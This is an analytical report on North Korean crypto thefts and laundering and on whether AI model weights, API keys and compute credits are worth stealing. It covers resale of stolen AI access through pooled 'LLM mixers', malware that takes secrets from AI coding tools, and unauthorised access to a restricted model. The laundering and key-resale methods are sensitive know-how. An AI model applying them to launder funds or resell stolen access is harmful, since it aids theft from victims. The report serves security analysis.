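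The Bybit theft was apparently too large for the usual brokers. According to the MSMT, the hackers brought in more North Koreans abroad and more outsiders, including a broker in Hong Kong who had cashed out over $100 million by April 2025. A broker in Russia handled at least $60 million, only some of it from Bybit. In Cambodia, a North Korean helped move funds so they could be cashed out elsewhere.

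Cambodia was also home to Huione Group, a financial company that laundered at least $37.6 million for North Korean hackers, including money from the DMM Bitcoin theft. The US Treasury proposed cutting Huione off from the American financial system in May 2025, and did so that October. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that between those dates, Huione was still sending about a million dollars a day in USDT to accounts at Binance. Huione had many other customers, so most of that money may have had nothing to do with North Korea. But the transfers show that a company the Treasury had publicly accused of laundering could keep using the world's largest crypto exchange.

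Since at least 2023, North Korean officials have also tried to trade directly in USDT, a stablecoin, without going through a broker. The MSMT describes a sale of military radios and ground radar to a customer in Laos who paid partly in USDT, a contract to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million, and a plan to buy an armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million. These sums are small compared with the thefts, and several of the deals may never have gone through. Still, some arms dealers accept stablecoins as payment, and few other things a hacker can steal can be spent so directly.

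### How much of the money gets through

The MSMT reports that by September 2025, seven months after the Bybit theft, North Korea's hackers had "likely" cashed out all of the $1.46 billion they stole. This cannot be literally true, since about 4 percent was already frozen in April, and the claim rests on information from one unnamed member state. The MSMT gives amounts for only two brokers, who together handled around $160 million, or about 11 percent of the total, so the public evidence covers only a small part of the claim. Apart from the frozen money, though, nothing contradicts it, and no one has reported a large recovery.

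If the claim is accurate, North Korea and its helpers turned about $200 million a month into currency. At that pace, converting the unfrozen money from Binance would take them about 17 months, until the spring of 2028. Ari Redbord, head of policy at TRM Labs, also expects it to take months or even years, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). He added that even a fraction of the money would make the theft worthwhile. If the brokers kept half of the $3.5 billion, North Korea would still receive more than the full amount stolen from Bybit.

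Most of the freezing after the Binance theft happened quickly. Tether blocked $971 million in USDT 37 minutes after the main wave of transfers, and three minutes later Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, blocked another $823 million, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). By the next day Tether's total had risen to nearly $1.57 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). White (2026), in *It’s always North Korea*, put the issuers' combined total that day at about $2.4 billion. The overall figure reached $2.85 billion by 3 November and then almost stopped growing. On 23 November, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reported that American agencies had helped to freeze, seize or return just over $2.9 billion.

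About three fifths of the assets frozen by late November were out of the thieves' reach within 40 minutes. The funds the launderers had converted into ether and bitcoin by then were much safer from freezing. On 31 October they held about $2.4 billion in the two currencies, by TRM Labs' count, and the FBI saw them converting the rest mainly into ether, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026).

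The launderers mixed very little of the money for about two weeks, then sped up. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) relays Elliptic's finding that they had mixed $149 million in bitcoin since the start of November, about 90 percent of it in four days. About a week later, AsiaOne put the total mixed at $342 million, roughly a tenth of the unfrozen money. More than $600 million had also passed through one decentralised exchange. The FBI had publicly asked the exchange's operators to block the money. Elliptic warns that the $600 million figure may count some money more than once, and it may overlap with the $342 million.

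TRM Labs estimates that the exchange earned up to $1 million in fees on the swaps, less than 0.2% of the total. The thieves therefore pay very little in fees to move stolen cryptocurrency, and their main expense is probably the broker at the end. Elliptic says the launderers will still need a broker for the money they have mixed. As of late November, there was no public evidence that anyone had turned the Binance money into cash, though Barnhart's account suggests that North Korea may have sold it in bulk at the start.

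The published figures also do not add up to the amount stolen. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported on 22 November that $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft. Together with the frozen $2.85 billion and the $149 million in mixed bitcoin, that makes about $5.35 billion, $1 billion less than the hackers took. Some of the missing money may have moved to wallets that Elliptic was not tracking. The dollar totals also change with coin prices, even if no coins move.

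Binance itself has recovered very little. At the start of December it got back $28 million, less than half a percent of the loss, with help from BitGo, a stablecoin issuer. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) calls this the first major recovery. The Justice Department has asked a court for the forfeiture of a further $1.1 billion, which is in USDC, according to *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (Casiano, 2026). Forfeiture would give the government ownership of the money as the proceeds of crime, and it could then return it. Binance may have to wait a long time for the frozen coins, but North Korea cannot spend them in the meantime.

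Laundering slowly carries other risks, because the authorities can seize whatever the thief has not yet moved. The man who stole almost 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 had moved only 21 percent of them by January 2022, when American agents decrypted a file containing his private keys. The agents seized nearly all the rest, by then worth $3.6 billion. But he lived in the United States and kept the file in online storage that agents could search with a warrant, and an officer in Pyongyang is much less exposed to American courts.

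### The Munchables case

Munchables was a game on a small blockchain called Blast. On 26 March 2024 someone on its development team, probably a North Korean IT worker, used malicious code planted in advance to withdraw 17,414 ether, worth $62.5 million. That is as much as some of North Korea's specialist hackers steal in a year. The MSMT's account of the theft is based on Chainalysis' records.

To sell the ether, the thieves had to move it off the Blast blockchain. Blast's own bridge had no limit on the amount but made users wait 14 days, which was far too long with the whole industry watching. Other bridges were faster but took at most three ether at a time, then worth about $10,800, so the thieves would have needed more than 5,800 transfers.

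The thieves managed to cash out $6,220, one ten-thousandth of what they had taken. The next day, after talks with Blast's founder, they returned the rest.

The MSMT thinks the thieves' trouble with laundering "likely contributed" to this decision. They first tried to move the ether within two minutes of the theft, which suggests they were improvising, and later attempts showed that they did not understand the limits on the bridges. Nobody has published what Blast's founder said to them, so a threat or a promise may also have contributed.

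More experienced thieves are better at laundering sums of this size or larger. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that hackers who took roughly $300 million from Kelp DAO, another cryptocurrency business, in April 2026 were moving about $175 million of it within days. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for that theft. The ether stolen from Munchables was genuine, and North Korea might well have been able to spend it if it had been on a larger blockchain or if the thieves had planned for Blast's limits.

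### A test of saleable loot

The thefts from Bangladesh Bank to Binance went wrong for the thieves in different ways, or did not go wrong at all. Comparing them suggests five conditions that stolen property should meet if a state is to earn a living from it:

1. **The thief can move it** to a place where someone will buy it. The Munchables thieves could not.
2. **A buyer can check that it is genuine.** Anyone can see on the ledger how much bitcoin a wallet holds, so a broker does not have to take a North Korean hacker's word for it. The broker can often see that the coins are stolen, too, and will want a discount for the risk.
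3. **Buyers exist at scale.** An unknown thief took $477 million from the collapsing exchange FTX in 2022 and, besides losing $31 million to a freeze, lost a good deal by selling more than the market could absorb at the going price. Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer* cites sources who expected the sheer size of the sum to hamper the laundering as well.
4. **It keeps its value until the thief can sell it.** After a large theft this may take months. The money from Ronin gained about 15 percent in the first six days, and it could as easily have lost that much.
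5. **The owner cannot cancel it.** "Cancel" here includes a freeze by whoever issued the asset or keeps the record of who owns it.

Stablecoins have their own column in the table because they differ so much from bitcoin and ether once a theft is known. The scores are judgements based on the cases above.

| Condition | Stolen bank transfer | Bitcoin or ether | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be moved | Partly: other banks have to pass it on | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes, until frozen |
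| Buyer can check it | Yes: the receiving bank confirms it | Yes, on the public ledger | Yes, on the public ledger |
| Buyers at scale | Yes: it is already currency | Yes, but large sums take months | Yes, but large sums take months |
| Keeps its value | Yes | Uncertain: the price may rise or fall | Yes, while the issuer honours it |
| Owner cannot cancel it | No, until someone withdraws it as cash | Mostly: no issuer, but exchanges can freeze deposits | No: the issuer can freeze it in minutes |

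Bank transfers meet three of the five conditions, yet the Bangladesh Bank hackers kept only 7 percent of what they tried to take. The number of conditions met is therefore a poor guide to what stolen assets are worth. A thief who cannot move an asset or find a buyer for it makes almost nothing, even if it meets the other conditions. Those conditions mostly affect the price. Buyers may still pay something for goods that they cannot fully check, or that they fear will lose value or be cancelled.

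An asset that the owner can cancel is still worth stealing if the thief can use or exchange it before the owner notices. The Binance hackers lost the stablecoins they still held when the issuers acted, but the issuers had no control over what the hackers had already swapped into ether. How much a thief makes depends on how long the owner takes to notice and how much the thief can use or exchange in that time.

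## Three views on whether AI assets are worth stealing for North Korea

AI assets share some of the features that make cryptocurrency worth stealing, but none has them all. A model's owner cannot disable a stolen copy of its weights, but the copy has no public market price. Stolen API keys and compute credits already have buyers, though they may not work for long.

Some writers on AI security expect profit-seeking hackers to steal AI assets next, while others doubt that a stolen model would sell for much. Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about hackers, thinks the way to profit is to use stolen AI to commit larger thefts. Only Recorded Future's argument focuses on North Korea, and the other two need some adapting before they apply to it.

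### AI assets as the next loot

This view is based on how much a model costs to make. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once a model is trained, generating about 750 words of text costs less than half a cent. RAND calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because one set of files contains the results of all its spending on computing, data and research. Sella Nevo, who led the study, said in an interview that a thief with the weights avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in costs (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

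More recent estimates are higher. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes model weights as "potentially worth billions". It gives North Korea's fake job applicants as an example of how foreign states seek access to American AI technology, and warns that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. This comes close to naming North Korea as a likely thief of weights, but the paper focuses on who might gain access rather than how they would sell what they stole.

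RAND also sorts attackers into five tiers by their resources. Nevo described the lowest tier as amateurs with a few days to spare and up to $1,000. He placed crime syndicates in the middle, with dozens of people and up to $1 million for an attack. Above them are state agencies that can put hundreds of people and up to $10 million into one operation. Nevo said that attackers in the lower tiers usually want money or do it for fun. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, also lists "financially driven criminals" among the possible thieves in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

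RAND mostly implies this criminal motive rather than arguing for it. Its report covers how to protect weights, not what they would sell for. Nevo was most worried that someone would use a stolen model to do something terrible, whatever the thief's motive.

North Korea does not fit easily into RAND's tiers, because it steals for money as criminals do but has the resources of a state. A company that has protected itself against criminals may therefore still be vulnerable to the RGB. When the American developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter security for the model's weights as a precaution, but aimed the measures at "non-state" attackers.

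People who expect AI theft to grow can also point to an existing trade in stolen AI access. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen AI credentials, as well as victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. LLMjacking means using or reselling someone else's paid access to a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. Average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief. Thieves have also tried to make money from whole models. SiliconANGLE reports that hackers took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it paid. That model was probably nothing like a frontier model.

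North Korea has also changed targets before, moving from banks to cryptocurrency around 2017, and it may do so again. Drawing on the American security company CrowdStrike, Gerut (2026) reports in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* that financial firms are next. This only partly supports the idea that AI companies will follow, since financial firms hold money, as cryptocurrency exchanges do. Moving to AI would be a bigger change, because North Korea would have to learn to sell something new.

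There was also little sign of such a move in early 2026. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that the company had not seen advanced persistent threat groups, the category that includes North Korea's hackers, attack frontier models directly. This is weak evidence, though, because copying weights is easy to miss and the best hackers are the hardest to detect.

### AI assets as poor loot

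A developer's spending on a model is a poor guide to what a thief could sell it for. A buyer will pay only for the stolen model's advantages over models they can already get, some of which are free. North Korea has to give brokers a share even of the cryptocurrency it steals, which is already money.

Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, makes the most direct case for doubting the price. It is a short blog post that Banerjee calls "hastily written", and it does not discuss North Korea. Banerjee imagines that other states might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model's weights, then gives three reasons why they might not:

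- Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a stolen model gives its buyer a small and temporary lead.
- It would be hard to earn the money back by selling access to the model. The original developer has more computing hardware and lower costs, and could undercut a stolen copy of its own product.
- The weights would not teach the buyer much about how to build the next model. They show how the developer structured the model, but few of the methods used to train it.

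The third reason is the weakest. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) treat training methods as an asset separate from the weights, spread across code, documents and researchers' memories. They think stealing these methods could save a rival years of work, and note that the weights can reveal some of them. Banerjee also concedes that hackers who could reach the weights would probably have taken many of the company's other secrets. North Korea might therefore have more to offer than the weights, and a buyer might pay more for the methods than for the model.

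Finding that buyer could be difficult. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would be interested. Few countries are doing this, and those that are tend to have capable hackers of their own. If a state can mount a serious operation for $10 million, as Nevo estimated, it may not want to pay North Korea ten times as much for the result. It might still pay if its own attempts had failed, or if it wanted someone else to take the blame.

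The buyer would also have to use the model discreetly, because the developer could probably recognise it if it were offered to the public. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then test any suspicious service with that phrase. A state caught running a stolen American model would face diplomatic consequences, and that risk should lower the price it is willing to pay.

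Banerjee adds that AI companies would tighten security after a theft, so attackers might have only one chance, but immediately doubts this. Having only one chance would matter more to North Korea than to a state that wants one particular model, because North Korea relies on repeated thefts. A $100 million sale would bring in less than a tenth of what it stole in 2024.

Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models. A model that made AI research five times faster, for example, could help a lagging country catch up, and no open-weight model could replace it. Nevo likewise thought that a stolen model might put its new owner years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A theft could therefore be valuable even in the view of a sceptic about the price, but the thief would have to take the right model at the right time and sell it before others caught up.

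Banerjee does not discuss API keys or compute credits, and little of this applies to them. Buyers for stolen access already exist, and they do not need a data centre to use it. A sceptic would have to argue instead that the trade is too small, or the keys too short-lived, to interest a state that can steal billions in cryptocurrency.

### AI as a tool for larger thefts

North Korea would not need a buyer if it used the AI itself. Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* makes this argument in response to outsiders gaining access to Claude Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The outsiders got in through someone at a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the model, and seem to have been hobbyists with no wish to do damage. Recorded Future asks what North Korea could earn with the same access.

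Its answer is based on how much labour a cryptocurrency theft takes. Hackers have to research a company, invent convincing identities, approach its engineers, move through its network and launder the proceeds. If AI speeds up these tasks, the same number of hackers can attempt more thefts, and a junior hacker can do work that used to need a senior one. Recorded Future thinks North Korea needs only "a 20-30% productivity gain", which is far less than AGI would offer.

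North Korea stole roughly $2 billion in 2025, so a gain of that size would be worth $400 million to $600 million a year, several times the one-off price that Banerjee imagines. But Recorded Future gives no basis for the percentage, and income may not rise in proportion to productivity. Most of the 2025 total came from the Bybit theft alone. Hackers who work 25 percent faster might manage another theft of that size, or they might only add a few small ones.

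Recorded Future also overstates two points that help its case. It describes hacking as North Korea's entire source of foreign currency, whereas the MSMT put cryptocurrency theft at about a third of that income in 2024. It says the Bybit hackers spent months on their target, but the first known intrusion at Safe came 17 days before the theft. If some large thefts already take so little time, AI has less planning time to save. Neither error defeats the argument, since even a state with other income would want more productive hackers.

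There is better evidence that AI helps hackers in general. Google reported in February 2026 that attackers were becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. It describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys to attack several victims.

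Anthropic's finding is partly bad news for Pyongyang. If a lone hacker can now do what used to take a team, North Korea's large trained workforce gives it less of an advantage over other thieves. More attacks by others could also push cryptocurrency exchanges to improve their defences.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) offers a reason to doubt that states gain much from AI. It examines how AI could raise the earnings of hackers who want money, but leaves out states on the grounds that they already have the resources they need and that the models of the time were unlikely to help them much. But AI models have improved greatly since then, and North Korea is a state that also hacks for money. Its best hackers may be scarce too, since TraderTraitor brings in most of the money. If so, a tool that brought other units closer to TraderTraitor's standard could be worth a great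 deal.

Recorded Future's case is weaker on whether North Korea needs to steal a model. The company says that North Korea does not need Mythos in particular and could use any model of similar ability. Security experts already believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive their targets, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). If ordinary accounts and open-weight models are good enough for this work, stealing a better model would add little. Theft makes more sense when the developer has restricted access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or when the developer's monitoring would catch a North Korean customer.

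Recorded Future wants governments to use sanctions to restrict access to AI, as they already do with missile technology. If its argument is right, investigators may also have less to trace. A sale leaves a buyer and a payment, but if North Korea kept a stolen model for its own hackers, the only visible result might be more cryptocurrency thefts.

### Where the views agree

The disagreement is mostly about money, not about whether North Korea could get access. RAND lists planting a job candidate among the ways to steal weights, and Recorded Future points out that North Korea already has people planted at technology companies. Nevo gave the example of a company that lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that at least one does is almost two in three. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each employee decides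 independently, but the example shows how quickly small doubts about individuals add up.

Nobody disputes that AI assets lose value over time, either, as owners cancel keys and newer models overtake old ones. Nevo replied that this matters less if the buyer wants the model for a harmful purpose, because a model that can help with a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears. That is a good reason for governments to worry about old weights, but such a buyer would pay a high price only if they could not get the same help elsewhere.

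The three views are also partly compatible, because they concern different assets. North Korea could sell API keys but find no buyer for model weights, and still profit from using both. If it did find a buyer for weights, it could sell one copy and keep another, which is impossible with bitcoin.

### Four questions that divide them

1. **Does stolen access earn enough?** People already buy stolen API keys and accounts, so the dispute is about scale. A trade worth a few million dollars a year would hardly interest TraderTraitor. It might suit North Korea's IT workers, who have far smaller sums to raise and often work where such keys are in use.
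2. **What would stolen weights fetch?** The answer could lie anywhere between almost nothing, if a free model would serve the buyer as well, and the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that the buyer would otherwise spend on training. It depends on how far ahead the model is, how long the lead lasts and what the buyer needs in order to run it.
3. **Who would buy?** A buyer would have to want the asset, be able to use it and accept the risk of dealing with North Korea. The victim is one possibility. North Korean IT workers, who already extort employers with stolen source code according to TechRadar's *FBI claims North Korean workers are hacking the US companies*, could make the same threat with a model.
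4. **Does use beat sale?** For keys and credits this is a direct choice, since whatever North Korea's hackers use up they cannot sell. For weights the two can go together, but each buyer adds to the risk that the developer learns of the theft. The value of using a stolen model also depends on how much better it is than the AI that North Korea can already get without stealing.

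## Whether stolen API keys and compute credits can earn real money

Criminals already steal API keys and cloud accounts from companies and sell access to people who want to use an advanced model for less than its developer charges. This trade can probably support a small gang, but it would have to grow enormously to matter to North Korea, whose hackers took $1.46 billion from Bybit in one day.

### How criminals resell AI access

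Google's November 2026 report on LLMjacking is based on thefts that Mandiant, its incident response business, investigated for clients. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, writes that the victims were in the Americas and Asia Pacific and worked in finance, retail, technology and transport. The thieves usually started with a working credential, such as a key that a programmer had accidentally left in public code. In several cases the victim had never used AI on its cloud account and the thieves turned the service on themselves, so even a company that doesn't use AI can receive a large bill for it.

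*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals specialise in obtaining credentials and others in selling the access. The sellers run what Google calls "LLM mixers", services that pool keys from many victims and use those keys to run customers' requests. Customers pay the mixer and never handle a stolen key. If one key stops working, the mixer can use another.

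One such service, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) puts the price of a legitimate plan at $100 to $250 and reports that Google thinks Jet Night needs stolen keys to make a profit. Google linked Jet Night to someone who sent more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

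If those requests account for the whole bill, each cost about $2, which is high. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, describes resellers that send tens of millions of requests a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges, or roughly a cent per request. Jet Night's customers may have sent very long requests to expensive models, or the bill may have built up over more than eight hours. The longer period fits slightly better with Google's statement, quoted by Muncaster, that charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations "before access was revoked".

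Google's report deals mainly with customers who are criminals, but Unit 42 found that many customers are ordinary software developers looking for cheap access. They use services that Unit 42 calls "transfer stations", many of which advertise in Chinese on shopping sites such as Taobao. SOCRadar, a company that monitors criminal markets, also finds the trade concentrated in China, where people cannot buy some American models directly.

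Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen some criminal customers use the access for attacks by AI agents, and warned of such attacks in a blog post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker who can do the job with a free model will not pay much for a stolen key, so open models also hold down the price resellers can charge.

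Some resellers get cheap AI access without hacking companies. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found resellers abusing free trials, sending requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, and sometimes using stolen credit cards. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* likewise describes flat-fee plans that depend on promotional offers. North Korea would have to compete with these resellers, who get their access for almost nothing and take much less risk.

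### Why the victim's bill is not the thief's income

The AI provider charges the victim its normal price for every request, but the thief earns only what customers pay. These amounts can differ greatly, especially when the reseller charges a flat fee. Jet Night charged $60 a month, so a $1 million bill equals one month's fees from more than 16,000 customers. With a hypothetical 1,000 customers, the service would have collected $60,000 that month, or 6 percent of what the victim owed.

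Jet Night could not close the gap by charging much more, because most of its customers could buy a legitimate plan for $100 to $250. Customers also use more when a stranger is paying. Someone who would never spend $5,000 a month on AI may well use that much on an unlimited plan, and the victim is billed for all of it while the reseller earns nothing extra.

Resellers who charge by use keep more. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reports that hackers in a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar took over poorly protected AI systems and sold access to them. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* names the shop as silver.inc, which offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the official price and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. At those prices, a thief who resold all of the $1 million in usage charged to a victim would take in $400,000 to $600,000 before paying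 whoever supplied the credentials.

A reseller can also earn money that never appears on a victim's bill. SOCRadar reports that resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model in nearly half of all requests while charging customers for the expensive one. Resellers also keep a copy of everything that passes through their servers. They can use it for fraud or sell it for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

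For North Korea, those copies might be worth more than the fees. A programmer at a cryptocurrency exchange who used a cheap reseller would send it the exchange's source code and sometimes passwords. A North Korean reseller could use these to plan a theft worth far more than any year's subscription fees. This is only a possibility, but it would give North Korea a reason to run an otherwise small business.

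### How many customers it would take

This table shows how many customers North Korea would need, at Jet Night's price, for income from stolen access to match what it already earns. The earnings figures come from the MSMT. The calculation treats all fees as profit, so the real numbers of customers would be higher.

| Sum to match | Months of subscription at $60 | Customers needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
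| One IT worker's quota, $10,000 a month | 2,000 | about 170 |
| All IT workers' earnings in 2024, lowest estimate, $350 million | 5.8 million | about 490,000 |
| Cryptocurrency stolen in 2024, $1.19 billion | 19.8 million | about 1.65 million |
| The Bybit theft, $1.46 billion | 24.3 million | about 2 million |

Two million paying customers would be a lot for a legitimate software company. A criminal service of that size would need advertising, customer support and a way to collect two million payments a month. The AI companies could easily find it by subscribing, sending a recognisable request and searching their own records for the key used to send it.

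The supply of keys is another obstacle. On silver.inc's terms, matching the theft from Bybit, a single victim, would take about 2,400 to 3,650 victims, each with a bill of $1 million. Most key thefts will run up much smaller bills.

The first row of the table is more relevant to North Korea. About 170 customers would cover one IT worker's quota, and such a worker already has false identities, ways to receive payment and colleagues whose computers hold API keys. The MSMT counts at least 1,000 of these workers abroad. If 1,000 workers each ran a service of this size, they would bring in $120 million a year, but they would be competing for the 170,000 customers this requires, so probably only a few could do it.

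### How long a stolen key works

The owner or the provider can cancel a stolen key at any time, so thieves use keys quickly. Unit 42 has investigated cases in which a reseller was using an exposed credential within minutes and ran up almost $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them.

Providers can see unusual use as it happens, but they may not bear the loss. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes developers whose charges rose that much in two days. A Google representative said that customers are responsible for protecting their own credentials. According to Unit 42, victims have little hope of getting the money back. A provider that can charge the victim has less reason to stop the misuse quickly than one that must absorb the loss, although it still risks losing the customer, and a small company may be unable to pay.

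Okta, an American company that sells login software, reports in *Signing in without actually signing in* that some providers detect the abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. To see what thieves can get, Okta also examined data from 5,871 computers infected with malware that steals passwords and other secrets. Someone had released the data free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026 to advertise a paid subscription.

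The data contained 24 API keys that still worked, or one for every 245 computers. They were for Google's Gemini, OpenAI and two other services. There were far more login sessions, which let a thief use someone's account without a password. Okta found 561 sessions for Anthropic, of which 164 had not yet expired. An unexpired session may still not work, since the owner may have logged out or changed the password. Paying customers have also probably already taken the best contents of free samples.

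Unit 42 thinks the credentials from recent attacks on software developers could supply resellers "for years". That would require many victims to keep using the same keys even after a widely reported attack. Some victims won't replace their keys, and Okta found stolen sessions that were still valid months later. But the supply seems more likely to last because criminals keep stealing new keys than because the old ones keep working.

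Cancelling one key may not end the theft. Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside a victim's cloud service. A spending limit is more dependable because it caps the loss even if nobody notices the theft. A reseller can earn at most a few hundred dollars a month from a key with a $500 monthly limit. Many accounts have no limit, because providers do not want to interrupt customers' work and customers do not always set one.

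### Compute credits as loot

Compute credits are harder to sell than API keys because they are normally tied to a single account, so the thief can sell them only by handing over that account. The buyer would then depend on the owner not changing the password and on the thief not selling the same account to someone else.

The thief can instead spend the credits on something that people will buy, such as AI use. A mixer can sell this in the same way as use billed to the victim later. Okta mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen key. At silver.inc's discounts, that much use would sell for $240,000 to $360,000.

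The older method is mining cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that keep a blockchain going in return for new coins. According to Truesec's *LLMjacking Is a New Cyber Threat*, criminals who hijack a company's computers most often use them for mining. A thief can use stolen credits to mine coins, which the provider can't cancel as it could the credits. Launderers swap stolen stablecoins for ether for a similar reason. Newly mined coins also have no history of theft on the public ledger, which should make them easier to sell than stolen coins.

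A thief who uses stolen cloud credits to mine cryptocurrency should expect to earn coins worth less than the credits, probably much less. If the coins were worth more than the rent on a cloud machine, honest miners would rent such machines until competition removed the profit. Reselling access to AI models looks more profitable, and Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to prefer it to mining in future.

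Prepaid credits also limit what a thief can take, because the theft ends when the balance runs out or expires, unless the account has a payment card attached. But spending credits does not produce a bill, so the owner may take longer to notice.

North Korea might not need to steal compute credits, because its IT workers already open accounts under false names as part of their job. People use the same method to get the small credits from free trials and promotional offers that resellers already exploit.

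### The five conditions

The same conditions that make some stolen money easier to spend also apply to stolen AI access. The scores are again judgements.

| Condition | Stolen API keys | Compute credits |
|---|---|---|
| Can be moved | Yes: a key is a short piece of text | Rarely: the thief has to sell the account or spend the credits |
| Buyer can check it | Partly: resellers can test a key, but their customers may not know which model they get | Yes, by logging in to the account |
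| Buyers at scale | Partly: many customers, who each pay little | Uncertain for accounts, better for the AI use they pay for |
| Keeps its value | No: it can reach its limit within hours | Only until someone spends them or they expire |
| Owner cannot cancel it | No: the owner and the provider can both cancel it | No: the provider can cancel them |

Stolen API keys are fairly easy to move and to find a buyer for, and a thief who can't do both makes almost nothing. Their short life mainly lowers the price, and mixers have partly solved that problem by pooling many keys, so that the pool keeps working as individual keys fail. Okta found that sellers of stolen login sessions also advertise software that checks whether a session is still valid, so a mixer can replace its stock as it fails.

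A thief cannot hold stolen API keys for a year until investigators lose interest, as they could with bitcoin. The income stops when the supply of new keys does. This makes it more like a wage than a bank robbery, and among North Korea's hackers it would suit the IT workers much better than TraderTraitor.

### Contagious Interview

North Korean hackers already steal the kind of credentials that resellers need. In one of their longest-running campaigns against programmers, which security companies call "Contagious Interview", they use fake job interviews and coding tasks that contain malware. The group behind it is known as "Famous Chollima" or "Void Dokkaebi". Cisco Talos' *BeaverTail and OtterCookie*, named after two of the group's programs, says the hackers want cryptocurrency and user credentials.

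The malware can collect API keys even when the hackers aren't specifically looking for them. Kudelski Security's *How DPRK's Contagious Interview campaign targets developers* found that one version copied all the settings that the programmer's computer had passed to the running software. Programmers often store keys in these settings.

More recently, the group has targeted specific AI tools. VPN Central's *Fake Gemini npm package steals Claude, Cursor, and other AI tool secrets* describes malware in a package that posed as a small utility for Google's Gemini and stole secrets from Claude Code, Cursor and four other AI coding tools. (npm is a public library of code that programmers download.) The Hacker News' *New wave of DPRK attacks uses AI* (2026) links the package to OtterCookie, one of the group's programs.

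Hughes, a programmer, points out in the blog post *Nation-State Hackers Are Targeting Your AI Agent Keys* that the folders these tools use hold past conversations and settings for other systems as well as keys. A programmer may have pasted a password or company code into a conversation with the AI, so even a hacker interested only in cryptocurrency would have good reason to search these folders. Searching them therefore doesn't show that the hackers want to sell AI access, or even use it.

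Cryptocurrency seems to be the main aim. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a North Korean group that attacks cryptocurrency developers and concentrates on valuable digital assets. Hutchins suspects that its members may have started as fraudulent IT workers. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interview lure to spread malware* finds that the hackers target programmers who hold wallet credentials, signing keys or access to the systems that build and release software. In March 2026 Trend Micro counted more than 750 infected code repositories.

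Tech Jack Solutions (2026), drawing on other companies' research, estimates that North Korean malware in developer tools caused losses of more than $12 million across 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets in the first quarter of 2026, or about $450 a wallet. A reseller charging $60 a month would need about 67,000 customers to take in as much in three months.

If each of those wallets was on a different computer, and one in 245 of the computers held a working API key, as in Okta's sample, the hackers would have collected roughly 110 keys. Each key would have to earn more than $100,000 to match the wallets. Programmers are much more likely than other people to have API keys, so this estimate of the number of keys is probably too low. At ten times Okta's rate, each key would need to earn about $11,000, which a few unprotected keys might do but a typical one probably would not. The same infection gives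 the hackers both wallets and keys, though, so selling the keys would be extra income for little extra work.

### The axios compromise

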